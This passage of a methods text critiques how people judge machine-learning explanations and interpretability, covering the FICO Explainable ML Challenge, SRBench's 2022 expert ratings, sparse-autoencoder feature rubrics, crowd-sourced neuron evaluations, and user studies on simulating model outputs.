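FICO, whose credit scores many American lenders use, ran a contest much closer to the case of the refused loan. It announced the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge in April 2018, with partners including Berkeley, Oxford and MIT (FICO, 2018). Teams received about 10,000 anonymised applications for credit secured on a home, with 23 inputs for each applicant. Their models had to predict whether the applicant would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.

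FICO combined two measures to pick the winner. One was how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who knew the field but could not see the model's prediction. The other was how long such a person took to go through them.

Hiding the prediction from the judges is a good idea. If a judge knows that the model predicted a default, an explanation that the applicant has missed three payments will look convincing because she already knows the conclusion. If she doesn't know the prediction, she has to rely on what she learns from the explanation. FICO could have gone further and asked the data scientists to predict the model's output. That would have been forward simulation, which has right and wrong answers. FICO did not say whether they did this or only rated how useful the explanations felt.

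Reading time is easy to measure with a stopwatch. But "your balance was too low" takes two seconds to read, and a contest that rewards speed will favour explanations like that unless usefulness counts for a lot. The outcome depends largely on how much usefulness a judge would give up to save a minute. FICO announced the winners without publishing the weights of the criteria, the number of judges or any scores.

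A team from IBM Research won the FICO Challenge and a team of students came second, according to NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge*. A team from Duke University received a FICO Recognition Award for a model that did not need a separate method to explain it.

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the Duke entry. The model groups related inputs into subscales, calculates a score for each subscale and combines these scores into a risk of default. An online tool shows the whole calculation. For example, an applicant with an external risk estimate of 33 receives 0.782, 0.748, 0.595 and 0.768 points for falling below four thresholds, and −1.094 for having an estimate on file, for a total of 1.799. The team also constrained the model to be monotonic in the inputs where lenders expect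 it, so that a better value on one of these inputs never raises the predicted risk.

For readers with less time, the tool gives shorter summaries, such as a statement that the model predicted default for all 594 other past applicants whose records averaged under 48 months. Chen and colleagues call them summaries of the model's behaviour because they describe a pattern in its predictions without reproducing the calculation.

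A data scientist would need far longer to go through the full calculation than to read a list of four reasons. Timing the data scientists may therefore have counted against the most transparent part of the entry, but nobody outside FICO can check this because the scores were not published. Chen and colleagues treat the award as an important sign that they are on the right path. Without the scores, however, it only shows that FICO's experts liked the entry, which is weak evidence that the model is useful to lenders.

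Chen and colleagues on the Duke team also argue that carefully designed subscale models may be no less accurate than black boxes. Rudin, a computer scientist on the team, claims more broadly in her slides that most machine-learning methods, including very simple models, are equally accurate on tabular data. These are a competitor's claims about its own kind of model, so they need independent confirmation. Even if they are correct, they do not show that FICO's judges chose wrongly, because the judges were scoring explanations.

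In their abstract on We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, Rudin and her co-author Radin also write that the contest's goal was to build a complicated black box and explain it, and that one team disobeyed by submitting an interpretable model. The public call, as reposted by Data Science Central, was less restrictive. The organisers wanted models "with both high accuracy and explainability" and written explanations of how a trained model worked. An interpretable model seems to qualify, although the full rules may have been stricter. An organiser should state whether teams may submit a model that is simple enough to understand without a separate explanation, since judges cannot easily compare such a model with an explanation of one that nobody can read.

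### One expert's trust in 2022

SRBench, a project that compares symbolic regression programs, ran a contest in 2022 with a track on real data from New York State. The programs had to produce formulas for forecasting COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths. In *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science*, de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues (2023) explain that they wanted an expert's view because interpretability depends on the knowledge of people in the field, which a count of symbols cannot capture.

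The organisers' simplicity score depends only on how many parts a formula has, so *f(g(h(x)))*, with four parts, scores better than *f(x) + h(x) · g(x)*, with eight. The organisers admit that the longer formula may be easier to reason about. SRBench had suggested in its rules that an expert might prefer a medical formula containing the body mass index, which any doctor would recognise, to a shorter one containing the logarithm of the square root of a patient's age.

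The committee had one member, the infectious-disease expert Maimuna Majumder. For each formula, she rated her agreement with the statement "I trust this model" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Trust is an odd substitute for interpretability, because Majumder could have understood a formula perfectly but distrusted it because it made no epidemiological sense, or found one hard to follow but trusted it because its forecasts matched the data.

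She had good reason to do the latter, since her screen showed each formula's accuracy (R², where 1 is a perfect fit), its simplicity score and plots of its forecasts. The organisers then took the harmonic mean of her rating and the same accuracy and simplicity scores. If those scores influenced her rating, they counted twice.

Showing an expert how accurate each formula is before she rates them can change which one wins. In an invented example, eight formulas compete, and for each criterion the best gets 8 points and the worst gets 1. Formula A is the most accurate but rather long, while B is simpler and makes more sense to the expert. B wins if she rates the formulas without seeing the accuracy figures, but A wins if she sees the figures and lets them guide her.

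| | Accuracy | Simplicity | Trust, numbers hidden | Harmonic mean | Trust, numbers shown | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4.80 | 8 | 6.00 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.63 | 5 | 5.29 |

The organisers could have avoided this by hiding the numbers from Majumder and adding them afterwards, or by showing her everything and letting her decide alone. SRBench's rules initially followed the second approach, and the formula the expert ranked first was to win. According to a later sentence on the same page, the organisers used the harmonic mean instead. The published ranking contains only the combined scores, so readers can't tell from it how much difference this made. SRBench (2022) released the contest's result files, so other researchers can look into it.

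The winning program, uDSR, scored 5.75, ahead of QLattice with 5.21. These scores are probably out of 8, averaged over the three forecasts. In the contest's other track, which used artificial data, the organisers took the harmonic mean of each program's ranks, with higher numbers for better programs. They say that the real-data track followed the same method, and eight programs appear in the final table on SRBench's results page. The raw scores could not have produced 5.75, because R² cannot exceed 1 and the harmonic mean of three positive numbers is always less than three times the smallest, which keeps the result below 3. The raw simplicity scores are also negative for any formula with more than a few parts, which makes them unsuitable for a harmonic mean.

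uDSR's score does not show a high level of trust, because a score based on ranks only compares a program with its rivals. It also depends on which programs enter. If a ninth program had entered and ranked last on every criterion, every other program would have gained one point on each criterion, and uDSR's score would have risen with no change to its formulas.

The choice of which formula to show Majumder also matters. Each program ran ten times, producing one formula per run. Under the rules, she was to see the formula with median accuracy, but de Franca and colleagues report that they selected the one most accurate on the test data. The median shows what a user can expect from an ordinary run. Choosing the best of ten makes every program look better than that, especially programs whose accuracy varies widely between runs.

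The organisers acknowledge that the expert's job was hard. She had to work out what an interpretable model was for her before she could compare formulas, and they say such improvised judgements may have distorted the results. Comparing the formulas in pairs would have been far more work, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of entries, from 28 pairs for eight formulas to 190 for twenty.

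ChaLearn's organisers labelled their videos by having online workers compare pairs of clips. The 10,000 clips make almost 50 million pairs, of which the workers compared 321,684, or well under 1%. The organisers then fitted a Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which gives each clip a strength *s* and assumes that people prefer clip *i* to clip *j* with probability *sᵢ* / (*sᵢ* + *sⱼ*). A clip with strength 3 should beat a clip with strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. A committee could rank explanations in the same way without first agreeing on what a score of 4 means, although the ranking would not show whether the best explanation was any good.

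### Blinding the entries

Majumder's screen also showed the name of the program that produced each formula. An infectious-disease expert may have had no opinion about QLattice or uDSR, but the same names reappeared for cases, hospitalisations and deaths, so a good impression of one formula could carry over to the next. SRBench also lists her as an organiser of the contest, although de Franca and colleagues state that four other people designed and ran it. None of this suggests that she was unfair, but hiding the names would have been easy and would have prevented them from influencing her judgement.

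An evaluator should replace names with codes, use new codes for each item and show the entries in a different random order to each judge. Judges should also not know whether the model's prediction was correct, because an explanation can easily look better when the prediction is correct than when it is a mistake.

Codes do not hide a team's style, so any ChaLearn juror who had read one of TUD's long reports would have recognised the next one. The organisers could have put both teams' content into the same template, but the layout was part of what the teams had designed, and an applicant would see it too. When style is part of the design, it is better to leave it unchanged and choose judges with no connection to any team.

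If the judges are meant to score ease of understanding before they see the points table, as in the sample rubric, the evaluator should collect and lock those scores before handing out the table.

An evaluator can also test a judge's consistency by including the same explanation twice under different codes. If the judge gives it a 2 and then a 4, her other scores are probably no more stable. This check would have been especially useful in 2022, when there was no second expert for comparison.

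### Discussion and Delphi rounds

Judges should score each explanation alone before discussing it. Once a senior analyst has called an explanation excellent, her junior colleagues may be reluctant to give it a 2, and five scores may reflect little more than her opinion. Discussion afterwards can help judges notice things they missed. If they revise their scores, the evaluator should keep both sets, since only the first shows how far the judges agreed independently.

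A Delphi procedure gives judges the benefits of discussion without a meeting. They send their scores and reasons to a coordinator, who returns an anonymous summary. The judges then revise their scores, and this repeats until the scores settle or the agreed number of rounds is complete. Because the summary is anonymous, judges can't tell which comments came from senior colleagues, and they can change their minds without embarrassment.

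Suppose five analysts use the sample rubric to score the transparency of an explanation that lists the applicant's income and balance and the points for each. Four of them give it a 4. The fifth has noticed that this version of the model also uses the applicant's postcode, which the explanation omits, so she gives it a 2. If the coordinator sends round only the median, the fifth analyst learns that her score is below it and may well move to 4, leaving the committee in full agreement on the wrong score. If the coordinator includes her reason, the other four can check the model, find the postcode and move to 2.

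Delphi is therefore most useful when judges know different things and can check each other's reasons. It also suits writing the rubric beforehand, when a committee has to agree on a single wording. It is a poor choice when judges are scoring how easy they found an explanation to understand. If one judge in five found it baffling, the evaluator needs to know that, and a judge who revises her score to fit the group's can hide it.

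Agreement in the final round can also be misleading. Judges may converge because they were persuaded, because they are tired of the questionnaire or because the stubborn ones have dropped out. Anonymity protects junior judges, but it also gives the only engineer's remarks about the model no more weight than another judge's guess. The coordinator has more influence than any judge because they decide which comments to pass on. A committee that uses Delphi should publish the scores from every round, the number of judges who left and the comments that the coordinator circulated.

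### Ties

ChaLearn kept a separate jury member to break ties. Both teams were placed first, although their mean scores differed by 0.4. In their results, Escalante and colleagues don't explain why those scores counted as a tie or say whether the extra juror voted.

Treating the teams as equal may have been sensible, because with only five or six judges, one generous or harsh judge can easily account for a gap of that size. But a committee should decide in advance what counts as a tie, or people will suspect that it chose the rule to suit the result. One workable rule is to recalculate the ranking leaving out each judge in turn, and to call a tie if the order ever changes. Suppose five judges prefer explanation A to B by 2, 1, 0, −1 and −1 points. A leads by an average of 0.2, but without the first judge B leads by 0.25, so this is a tie.

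An extra judge can break a tie if she scores the same blinded entries with the same rubric and doesn't see the earlier scores. Her vote produces a winner but adds little evidence, because the result now rests on one more person's opinion. The organisers of a contest with a single prize may have to accept that, but a bank choosing between two ways of explaining refusals doesn't need a winner and could pick the cheaper one or test both on applicants.

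## Rating the features found inside a neural network

The contest juries scored explanations of a model's output, but researchers also use human judges to study what the parts inside a network do. A neural network consists of small units called neurons, and each neuron produces a number, called its activation, for every input. A rater looks at the inputs that gave one neuron its highest activations and judges whether they share a single meaning. If they are all passages of Hebrew, the neuron may be detecting Hebrew.

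Many neurons have no single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a small language model in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the first one's activity as a sum of many candidate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature is a combination of neurons, not an input variable such as income or age, and may have a clearer meaning than any neuron alone.

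### Anthropic's 14-point rubric

Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. They wanted to know whether the features made more sense than the neurons, and wrote that they had no measure they trusted more than human judgement. Their rater looked at the tokens (words or pieces of words) that activated a feature and the tokens that the feature made the model more likely to produce next. The rater then formed an interpretation, such as "Hebrew text", and scored it.

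| What the rater scores | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the tokens that become more likely fit it | 0–3 |
| If some of those likelier tokens don't fit, whether the effects on them are clearly separate in size from the effects on those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

Without the points for specificity, a rater could interpret every feature as "text" and find that all the tokens fit. The maximum score is 14, because a feature with full marks for the more likely tokens has no misfits, so it cannot earn the extra point below.

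Adam Jermyn, who wrote the rubric with Nick Turner, did all the scoring. He was blinded and scored a random set of 162 features and neurons. To avoid judging them only by their strongest examples, the researchers divided the range from zero to the highest activation into 11 equal intervals and had him score intervals separately. He scored 412 intervals, about two and a half per feature or neuron.

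The median feature interval scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. Bricken and colleagues "very subjectively" considered a feature quite interpretable if it scored above 8.

One rater's harshness is unlikely to explain a difference that large, since he was equally harsh on features and neurons. But he was an author of both the paper and the rubric, and nobody else's scores show whether another person would have found the same meanings. He may also have been able to tell features from neurons despite the blinding.

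The researchers also tested features from a version of the model whose weights they had shuffled, which removed everything it had learned. Some of those features were still easy to interpret because they fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". The autoencoder had picked up a regularity in the text rather than something in the model. These features scored lower on the rubric than those from the trained model, partly because their effects on the model's output made no sense. A rater who saw only the activating text would have had no reason to score them lower.

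### Scoring a Hebrew feature

Bricken and colleagues describe several features in detail, including one that responds to Hebrew. The scores here illustrate how the rubric works and are not Jermyn's.

The rater interprets the feature as "Hebrew text". In the interval with the strongest activations, nearly all the tokens are Hebrew, and most of the exceptions are spaces and punctuation marks, which Hebrew also uses. The tokens that the feature makes much more likely are Hebrew characters or fragments of them. The rater gives 3 for confidence, 5 for the activating tokens, 3 for the likelier tokens, 0 for the extra point, which doesn't apply, and 3 for specificity, for a total of 14.

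The feature also fires weakly on other languages, especially those with their own scripts, so in a low interval the rater might give only 2 for the activating tokens. The other scores concern the interpretation as a whole, and if they stay the same, the total is still 11. Even an interval in which no token fitted would get 9, above the researchers' informal threshold of 8. An evaluator who uses this rubric should therefore publish the score for activating tokens as well as the total.

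Bricken and colleagues found that tokens in the higher activation intervals fitted their interpretations better than those in the lower ones. They suggest that a feature may point in a slightly different direction from the one they were looking for, a difference that would show up mostly in its weak activations.

### Blinded pairs at Google DeepMind

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a paper from Google DeepMind, compared a new type of sparse autoencoder with the standard type. Five people rated 150 features from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B. They saw the features in random order and did not know which autoencoder, or which part of the network, each one came from. For each feature, they judged whether its behaviour could be explained, particularly in its strongest examples. The paper concluded that the two types were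 similarly interpretable.

The raters judged equal numbers of features from both autoencoders at every location in the network, so the researchers could compare the results in pairs. A strict rater or a layer that is hard to understand lowers both scores in a pair equally, so this design protects against an unusual rater better than Anthropic's did. However, the totals imply that only one person rated each feature, because five raters judging 150 features from two autoencoders works out to 15 locations per rater. This let the researchers cover more features, but they could not check whether two people would agree about the same one.

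The question was also less demanding than Anthropic's rubric. A rater who thinks "these are all numbers" has found an explanation, even if the feature responds only to years. The raters concentrated on the strongest examples, so they were likely to miss weaker activations with a different meaning.

### What the strongest examples hide

Suppose a neuron in an image model responds only to dalmatians. A rater sees the nine photographs that activate it most, all of dalmatians, and has to say whether the description "dog" fits. Both "dog" and "animal" fit all nine photographs, although both are broader than what the neuron responds to.

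The rater has measured recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that match the description. Recall does not show whether other inputs that match the description, such as photographs of poodles, also activate the neuron. An alternative measure is the correlation, across the whole collection, between the neuron's activation and the presence of the described thing. In an invented collection of 1,000 photographs, the neuron has an activation of 1 for each of the 10 dalmatians and 0 for every other photograph.

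| Description | Matching photographs | Recall | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Dog | 100 | 100% | 0.30 |
| Animal | 400 | 100% | 0.12 |

Bricken and colleagues' intervals would not have solved this problem, because they contain only inputs that activate the feature. Another feature in the paper activates on base64, which writes computer files as strings of letters and digits, but it does not activate on many single digits in those strings. The autoencoder found a separate feature for those digits. A rater who interpreted the first feature as "base64 text" could give it full marks without seeing the digits that don't activate it.

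In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) name cost as one of the main reasons why crowd-sourced studies measure only recall. To measure recall, raters need to label only the inputs that strongly activate the neuron, while measuring correlation in principle requires labelling every input in the collection.

### Asking a crowd about the whole collection

In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a way to estimate the correlation from far fewer labels and made the rater's job easier. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, saw a description and 15 images and selected the images that contained the thing described. A computer then compared their selections with the neuron's activations, so workers only had to recognise a dalmatian, for example, instead of deciding whether a neuron was interpretable.

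Having three people label all 50,000 images in the full collection would cost about $600 for one description of one neuron. A random sample is cheaper but usually misses the images the researchers need. If 50 of the images show a dalmatian, there is more than an 80% chance that a random sample of 180 will include none of them.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore choose images according to how much each is likely to contribute to the correlation. For each image, let *a* be how far the neuron's activation is from its average, and *c* how far the label is from its average, both in standard deviations. The correlation is the average of *a* × *c* over the collection, so images with a large product affect it most. They don't know *c* until people have labelled the images, but they can estimate it with SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They then pick images with a probability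 that depends mainly on the size of the estimated product, but give random selection a 20% share so that every image can be chosen.

This sample contains far too many dalmatians to represent the collection, so the researchers weight the answers to correct for this. If an image was 20 times as likely to appear as it would have been in a random sample, its answer counts for a twentieth as much. Without the correction, the extra high-activation images would again favour descriptions that fit the strongest examples.

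In a simulation in the supplement to *Beyond Top Activations*, poor estimates from SigLIP removed the method's benefit but did not make the results worse than random sampling. The researchers grouped neurons by how well SigLIP could detect what they responded to. Where detection was almost perfect, the method reduced the average error in the correlation from 68% with random sampling to 9%. Where detection was close to guessing, the error was about 27% with either approach.

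### Correcting the crowd's mistakes

Workers in the study's validation test answered wrongly about 23% of the time. At that rate, one worker labelling the whole collection would mistakenly report dalmatians in about 11,500 images, when only 50 images contain them. A majority vote among three workers would still leave thousands of these false reports.

The researchers instead use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely the thing is to be present, given the votes and how rare it is. Before anyone votes, they assume a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19. Each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, and each "no" divides them by the same amount. Two "yes" votes and one "no" give a probability of only 15%, although a majority vote would have counted the image as a dalmatian. Three "yes" votes give 66%.

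Another version replaces the 5% with SigLIP's estimate. If that estimate is 50% for a dalmatian, the same two-to-one vote gives 77%. This version was more accurate in their tests with a limited number of ratings, but its scores combine people's ratings with a model's estimate, so they don't measure human judgement alone.

Oikarinen and colleagues report that the choice of images cuts the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, and the correction cuts the ratings needed per image by a factor of about 3. Together they reduce the total number of ratings by a factor of about 40. Evaluating one description of one neuron costs $2.16, with 180 images and three workers rating each image. They tested five methods of describing neurons on 100 neurons from each of two image models, for $2,160 instead of an estimated $90,000.

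The size of the saving depends on the test conditions. An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), reported a 150-fold saving and a 13% error rate among workers, based on five neurons with unambiguous meanings. The later test used ten neurons. Even with the newer design, the researchers expect the estimate for a single neuron to be off by 20% to 25%, so the method is better suited to comparing averages over many neurons than to ranking two of them.

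### Who won, and with whose help

The Linear Explanations method had the highest average correlation, 0.21, when the researchers included SigLIP's estimates. CLIP-Dissect came second with 0.15. Two newer methods based on large language models did worse, which Oikarinen and colleagues attribute partly to the methods' focus on the examples that activate a neuron most strongly. Descriptions written from those examples tend to be too specific and leave out what activates the neuron more weakly. A study that showed raters only the strongest examples might well have missed this fault, since raters would have judged the descriptions against the same kind of examples used to write them.

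Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect may be partly due to SigLIP, because the winning version uses SigLIP's labels to find its descriptions and SigLIP also helps to judge them. Without SigLIP's estimates in the vote, Linear Explanations still came first on both image models, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant on either (*p* = 0.06 and 0.43). SigLIP also helped to choose the images in both cases, although the weighting should correct for that.

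The best average, 0.21, is also low in absolute terms. It is below the 0.30 that "dog" scored in the invented example, for a neuron that responds only to dalmatians. The low figures may come partly from poor descriptions and partly from neurons that no short description fits. They may also reflect the workers' limited knowledge. According to the supplement, a crowd might favour simple descriptions over ones that require expertise. For a model that analyses mammograms, the evaluator would have to pay radiologists instead of crowd workers.

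### Picking the image that activates a unit

Interpretability can also be measured without descriptions, by testing whether people can predict what activates a unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) did this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using methods from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive things. They showed participants images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it least, then asked which of two new images also activated it strongly. They tested 80 units in each of nine models and concluded that more capable models were not necessarily more interpretable. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) puts the cost of the experiment at $12,000.

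In the prediction test, as in forward simulation, the model's behaviour determines the right answers. Suppose a unit responds to grass, but its strongest examples happen to be photographs of dogs on lawns. A rater who thinks the unit detects dogs may give it full marks for interpretability, and the rating would not reveal her mistake. In the prediction test, she might have to choose between a dog on a sofa and an empty football pitch, and she would wrongly pick the dog because she doesn't know that the unit responds to grass.

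A correct answer is evidence that what she learned from the examples also applies to a new image. It doesn't show that she can put it into words, or that she has the right idea. If the choice had been between a dog on a lawn and a parked car, she would have answered correctly even if she believed that the unit detected dogs. The new images need to distinguish between the plausible interpretations, and pairs chosen only by activation may not do that.

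Results also depend on what participants study beforehand. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) reports that in earlier experiments of this kind, people predicted activations better from natural images than from feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that researchers generate to activate a unit. The paper also argues mathematically that if a person can predict one unit correctly, that doesn't guarantee they can predict another, even if researchers visualise both the same way. An evaluator therefore has to sample enough units rather than rely on a few that worked well.

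### Passing by elimination

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) showed with a control experiment that participants can also succeed without understanding the unit. The experiment repeated the test for two of the nine models but replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the activation range, which revealed almost nothing about what the unit detected. Participants should have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

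They apparently used the least activating images to work out what the unit did not respond to. If those images all show corn and one of the two new images does too, the other is the better guess.

Zimmermann and colleagues reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's baseline, which is its result in the control experiment, and find that the order reverses. But ResNet-50 had less room to improve, and both models gained roughly 57% of the points available above their baselines (23 of 40 for ResNet-50 and about 26 of 46 for ViT-B/32). The control experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust the original three-point difference, but does not establish that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable. Tests with two answer choices should include a similar control, since the chance of guessing correctly may not be 50%.

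### Clicking and describing

Colin and colleagues then replaced the choice between two images with two tasks that participants could not answer by elimination. They used features from sparse autoencoders in six image models. Participants studied nine images that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps showing where it fired in each one, and a synthetic image. In one task they clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to fire. In the other they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the quality checks.

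The researchers scored each click from 0 to 100 against a heatmap of the new image, with 50 for a spot of average intensity. They used a computer to score how well the descriptions matched the feature's images and how closely different people's descriptions agreed. A heatmap only estimates where a feature fires, but the models ranked in broadly the same order when the researchers located it another way. To measure how well descriptions matched the images, the researchers used a version of the image-and-text model CLIP, even though CLIP was one of the six models under test. Six alternatives gave similar results. The agreement score doesn't depend on CLIP, but people can agree on a wrong description, such as "dog" for the unit that responds to grass.

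ViT-B, a model trained on labelled images, had a median score of 86 for clicks. The four newer general-purpose models, which many other systems are built on, scored between 71 and 80. They also did worse than ViT-B on both measures of the descriptions. A model's performance on other tasks did not predict how interpretable its features were, though with only six models the study could have missed a weak or moderate relationship.

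The confidence ratings are the closest thing in the study to an ordinary rating of interpretability, and they were misleading for DINOv2. Participants were most confident about its features, averaging 3.68 out of 5. Yet DINOv2 had the lowest score for clicks, and the descriptions of its features agreed least and matched the images second worst. Average confidence ranged only from 3.38 to 3.68 across models, so the exact order shouldn't be given much weight.

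## Testing whether lay people understand

In Colin and colleagues' study, people were most confident about the features they located worst. An evaluator therefore has to test understanding with questions that have right answers. Most people who receive an explanation from a bank have no training in machine learning, so the questions must also make sense to them.

### Five kinds of question

Suppose participants have studied the bank's points table (one point per $1,000 of income, five per $1,000 in the account, 120 to pass). The evaluator could ask any of these questions.

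| Test | Sample question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Omar earns $60,000 and has $10,000 in his account. Will the model approve him? | No. He has 60 + 50 = 110 points. |
| Counterfactual simulation | Would the decision change if Omar had $12,000 in his account? | Yes. He would have 120 points. |
| Spotting a mistake | Grace earns $110,000 and has $1,000 in her account, so the model refuses her. She also has $200,000 at another bank. Should a loan officer look again? | Yes. The model does not count her other savings. |
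| Matching | Here are ten of the model's decisions. Which of these four descriptions fits them? | The description of the points table. |
| Factual question | How many points does an applicant get for each $1,000 in the account? | Five. |

An evaluator choosing among these tests should consider where each answer key comes from. For both kinds of simulation, the key comes from running the model, so someone who follows an unfaithful explanation perfectly will still get answers wrong. For a factual question, the key comes from the explanation, so a reader can get full marks even if the explanation is false. To write the key for Grace's case, the evaluator needs facts from outside both the model and the explanation.

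Factual questions are still worth including because they help show where participants' understanding fails. If participants can't recall how many points a balance earns, their wrong predictions about Omar probably come from a reading problem. If they know the points but predict badly, they may not know how to combine them.

*On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers* (2023) used forward simulation to test image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with learned examples. Participants correctly predicted 96% of ProtoPNet's decisions from its explanations, but only 49% of ProtoPool's. The paper attributes people's difficulty with ProtoPool to the fact that one learned example can belong to several classes.

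### Visible workings and unnoticed mistakes

Many researchers assume that people understand a model better when it uses few inputs and its workings are visible. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had help from a model that adds up weighted inputs. The model used either two inputs or eight, and it either displayed its weights or hid them. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same eight facts about each one, and on ordinary apartments all four models made the same predictions after rounding. Any difference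 between these four groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the weights of the two-input model learned that it adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000. Participants practiced on ten apartments. For each of twelve new ones, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the selling price themselves. The simulation error is the distance between the guess and the prediction, so someone who guesses $900,000 when the model predicts $1.2 million is off by $300,000.

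The group that saw the weights of the two-input model had the smallest simulation error, as the researchers expected. The group that saw all eight weights had the largest error, even compared with the groups that saw no weights. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but they found the same result in their second experiment.

Better prediction did not lead to better use of the model. People who saw the simple, visible model followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the hidden model with eight inputs. Participants with any of the models estimated ordinary prices better than those without one, but they would have done even better by always copying the model's prediction.

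To test whether people noticed mistakes, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-input model values it at 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which is far too high because hardly anyone wants three bathrooms with one bedroom. People who were shown the weights could see that the error came from adding $350,000 for each bathroom, yet they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who were not shown them. For a less odd apartment with two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's prediction.

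Three more experiments tested possible explanations:

- With 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, to match typical American ones, the results were nearly the same. Unfamiliarity with New York prices was therefore not the cause.
- In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model. People who saw the weights now corrected the mistakes as well as the others did.
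- In the fourth, 800 people used the two-input model, and half of them saw a warning that certain apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, the visible weights again made people worse at correcting the price. With it, there was no significant difference.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that seeing the weights overloaded people with information, so they missed what was odd about the apartment. The effect of the warning fits this account. But the visible model in the fourth experiment had only two weights and a subtraction, which is too little to overload most people. They may instead have been busy checking the sum. Either way, a bank that shows its loan officers the points table should not assume that they will catch cases like Grace's.

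Another problem with the first two experiments was that participants gave their final price with their guess about the model's prediction still on the screen. Someone who had just worked out that the model would predict $1.5 million may have stayed near that figure, so the simulation question may have interfered with the test of whether people notice the model's mistakes. The researchers dropped the simulation question from the fourth experiment, and the effect remained. Evaluators who want to ask both kinds of question can avoid this problem by putting them to different people.

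### What slows readers down

If too much detail can hurt, an evaluator needs to know which kinds to cut. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied sets of rules in six experiments, each with 150 recruits from Mechanical Turk. Three experiments were about which meals an alien would like, and three were about which medicines it should take. One rule was that the alien wants dairy or vegetables when the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or when it is calm.

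Participants had no prior knowledge of what aliens eat, so they had to rely on the rules. Each question was about a different alien, which discouraged them from carrying over what they had learned. An on-screen dictionary listed bagels and rice, for instance, as grains.

Participants answered three types of question. They chose a meal that would satisfy the alien (simulation), checked whether a suggested meal would satisfy it (verification), or decided whether changing one observation would change the alien's satisfaction (counterfactual). The researchers estimated how much time each kind of complexity added to a correct answer.

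| Change to the rules | Medicine version | Meal version |
|---|---|---|
| One more defined concept | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds |
| One more line | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 second |
| One more item in each line's recommendation | +2.4 seconds | +1.6 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +1.9 seconds (not significant) | +0.9 seconds (not significant) |
| Concepts written out in place instead of named | −13.0 seconds | −7.9 seconds |

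The paper's results table shows that, after correction for multiple tests, extra lines and items had significant effects only in the medicine version. The text gives the meal version instead, apparently by mistake.

A defined concept is a name for a combination of conditions. A bank might define a "thin file" as less than two years of credit history or less than $500 in the account, and then refuse anyone with a thin file. Participants answered faster when the rules spelled out the conditions each time, even though names make the rules shorter. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that a named concept makes the reader consult two lines instead of one, and they ask whether familiarity matters. Their concepts were arbitrary, and customers may well read a familiar one such as "student" faster than its definition.

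None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, but complicated rules may still cause mistakes. The researchers told participants to put accuracy ahead of speed, so people who found a question hard could take longer over it. In pilot studies with time limits, accuracy was much lower. The analysis also covers only 367 of the 900 recruits, because the researchers excluded everyone who failed the practice questions and six people who spent over five minutes on one question.

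Participants made more mistakes on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions and took about 9 to 21 seconds longer, probably because they had to work out the result twice. An explanation will therefore score lower on a test of counterfactual questions than on a test of simulation questions, so evaluators should not compare scores from the two.

Lage and colleagues wrote all the rules by hand instead of deriving them from a model. Their experiments show how well people follow such rules, but they did not test faithfulness, which is whether the rules would accurately describe a real model.

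### When the right answer is "cannot tell"

A careful reader could answer all the questions so far. But the refused applicant may want to know something her explanation does not cover, and she may not realise this. Her weighted list shows that age contributed nothing to her score. She might conclude that age never affects the model's scores, although the list covers only her own application.

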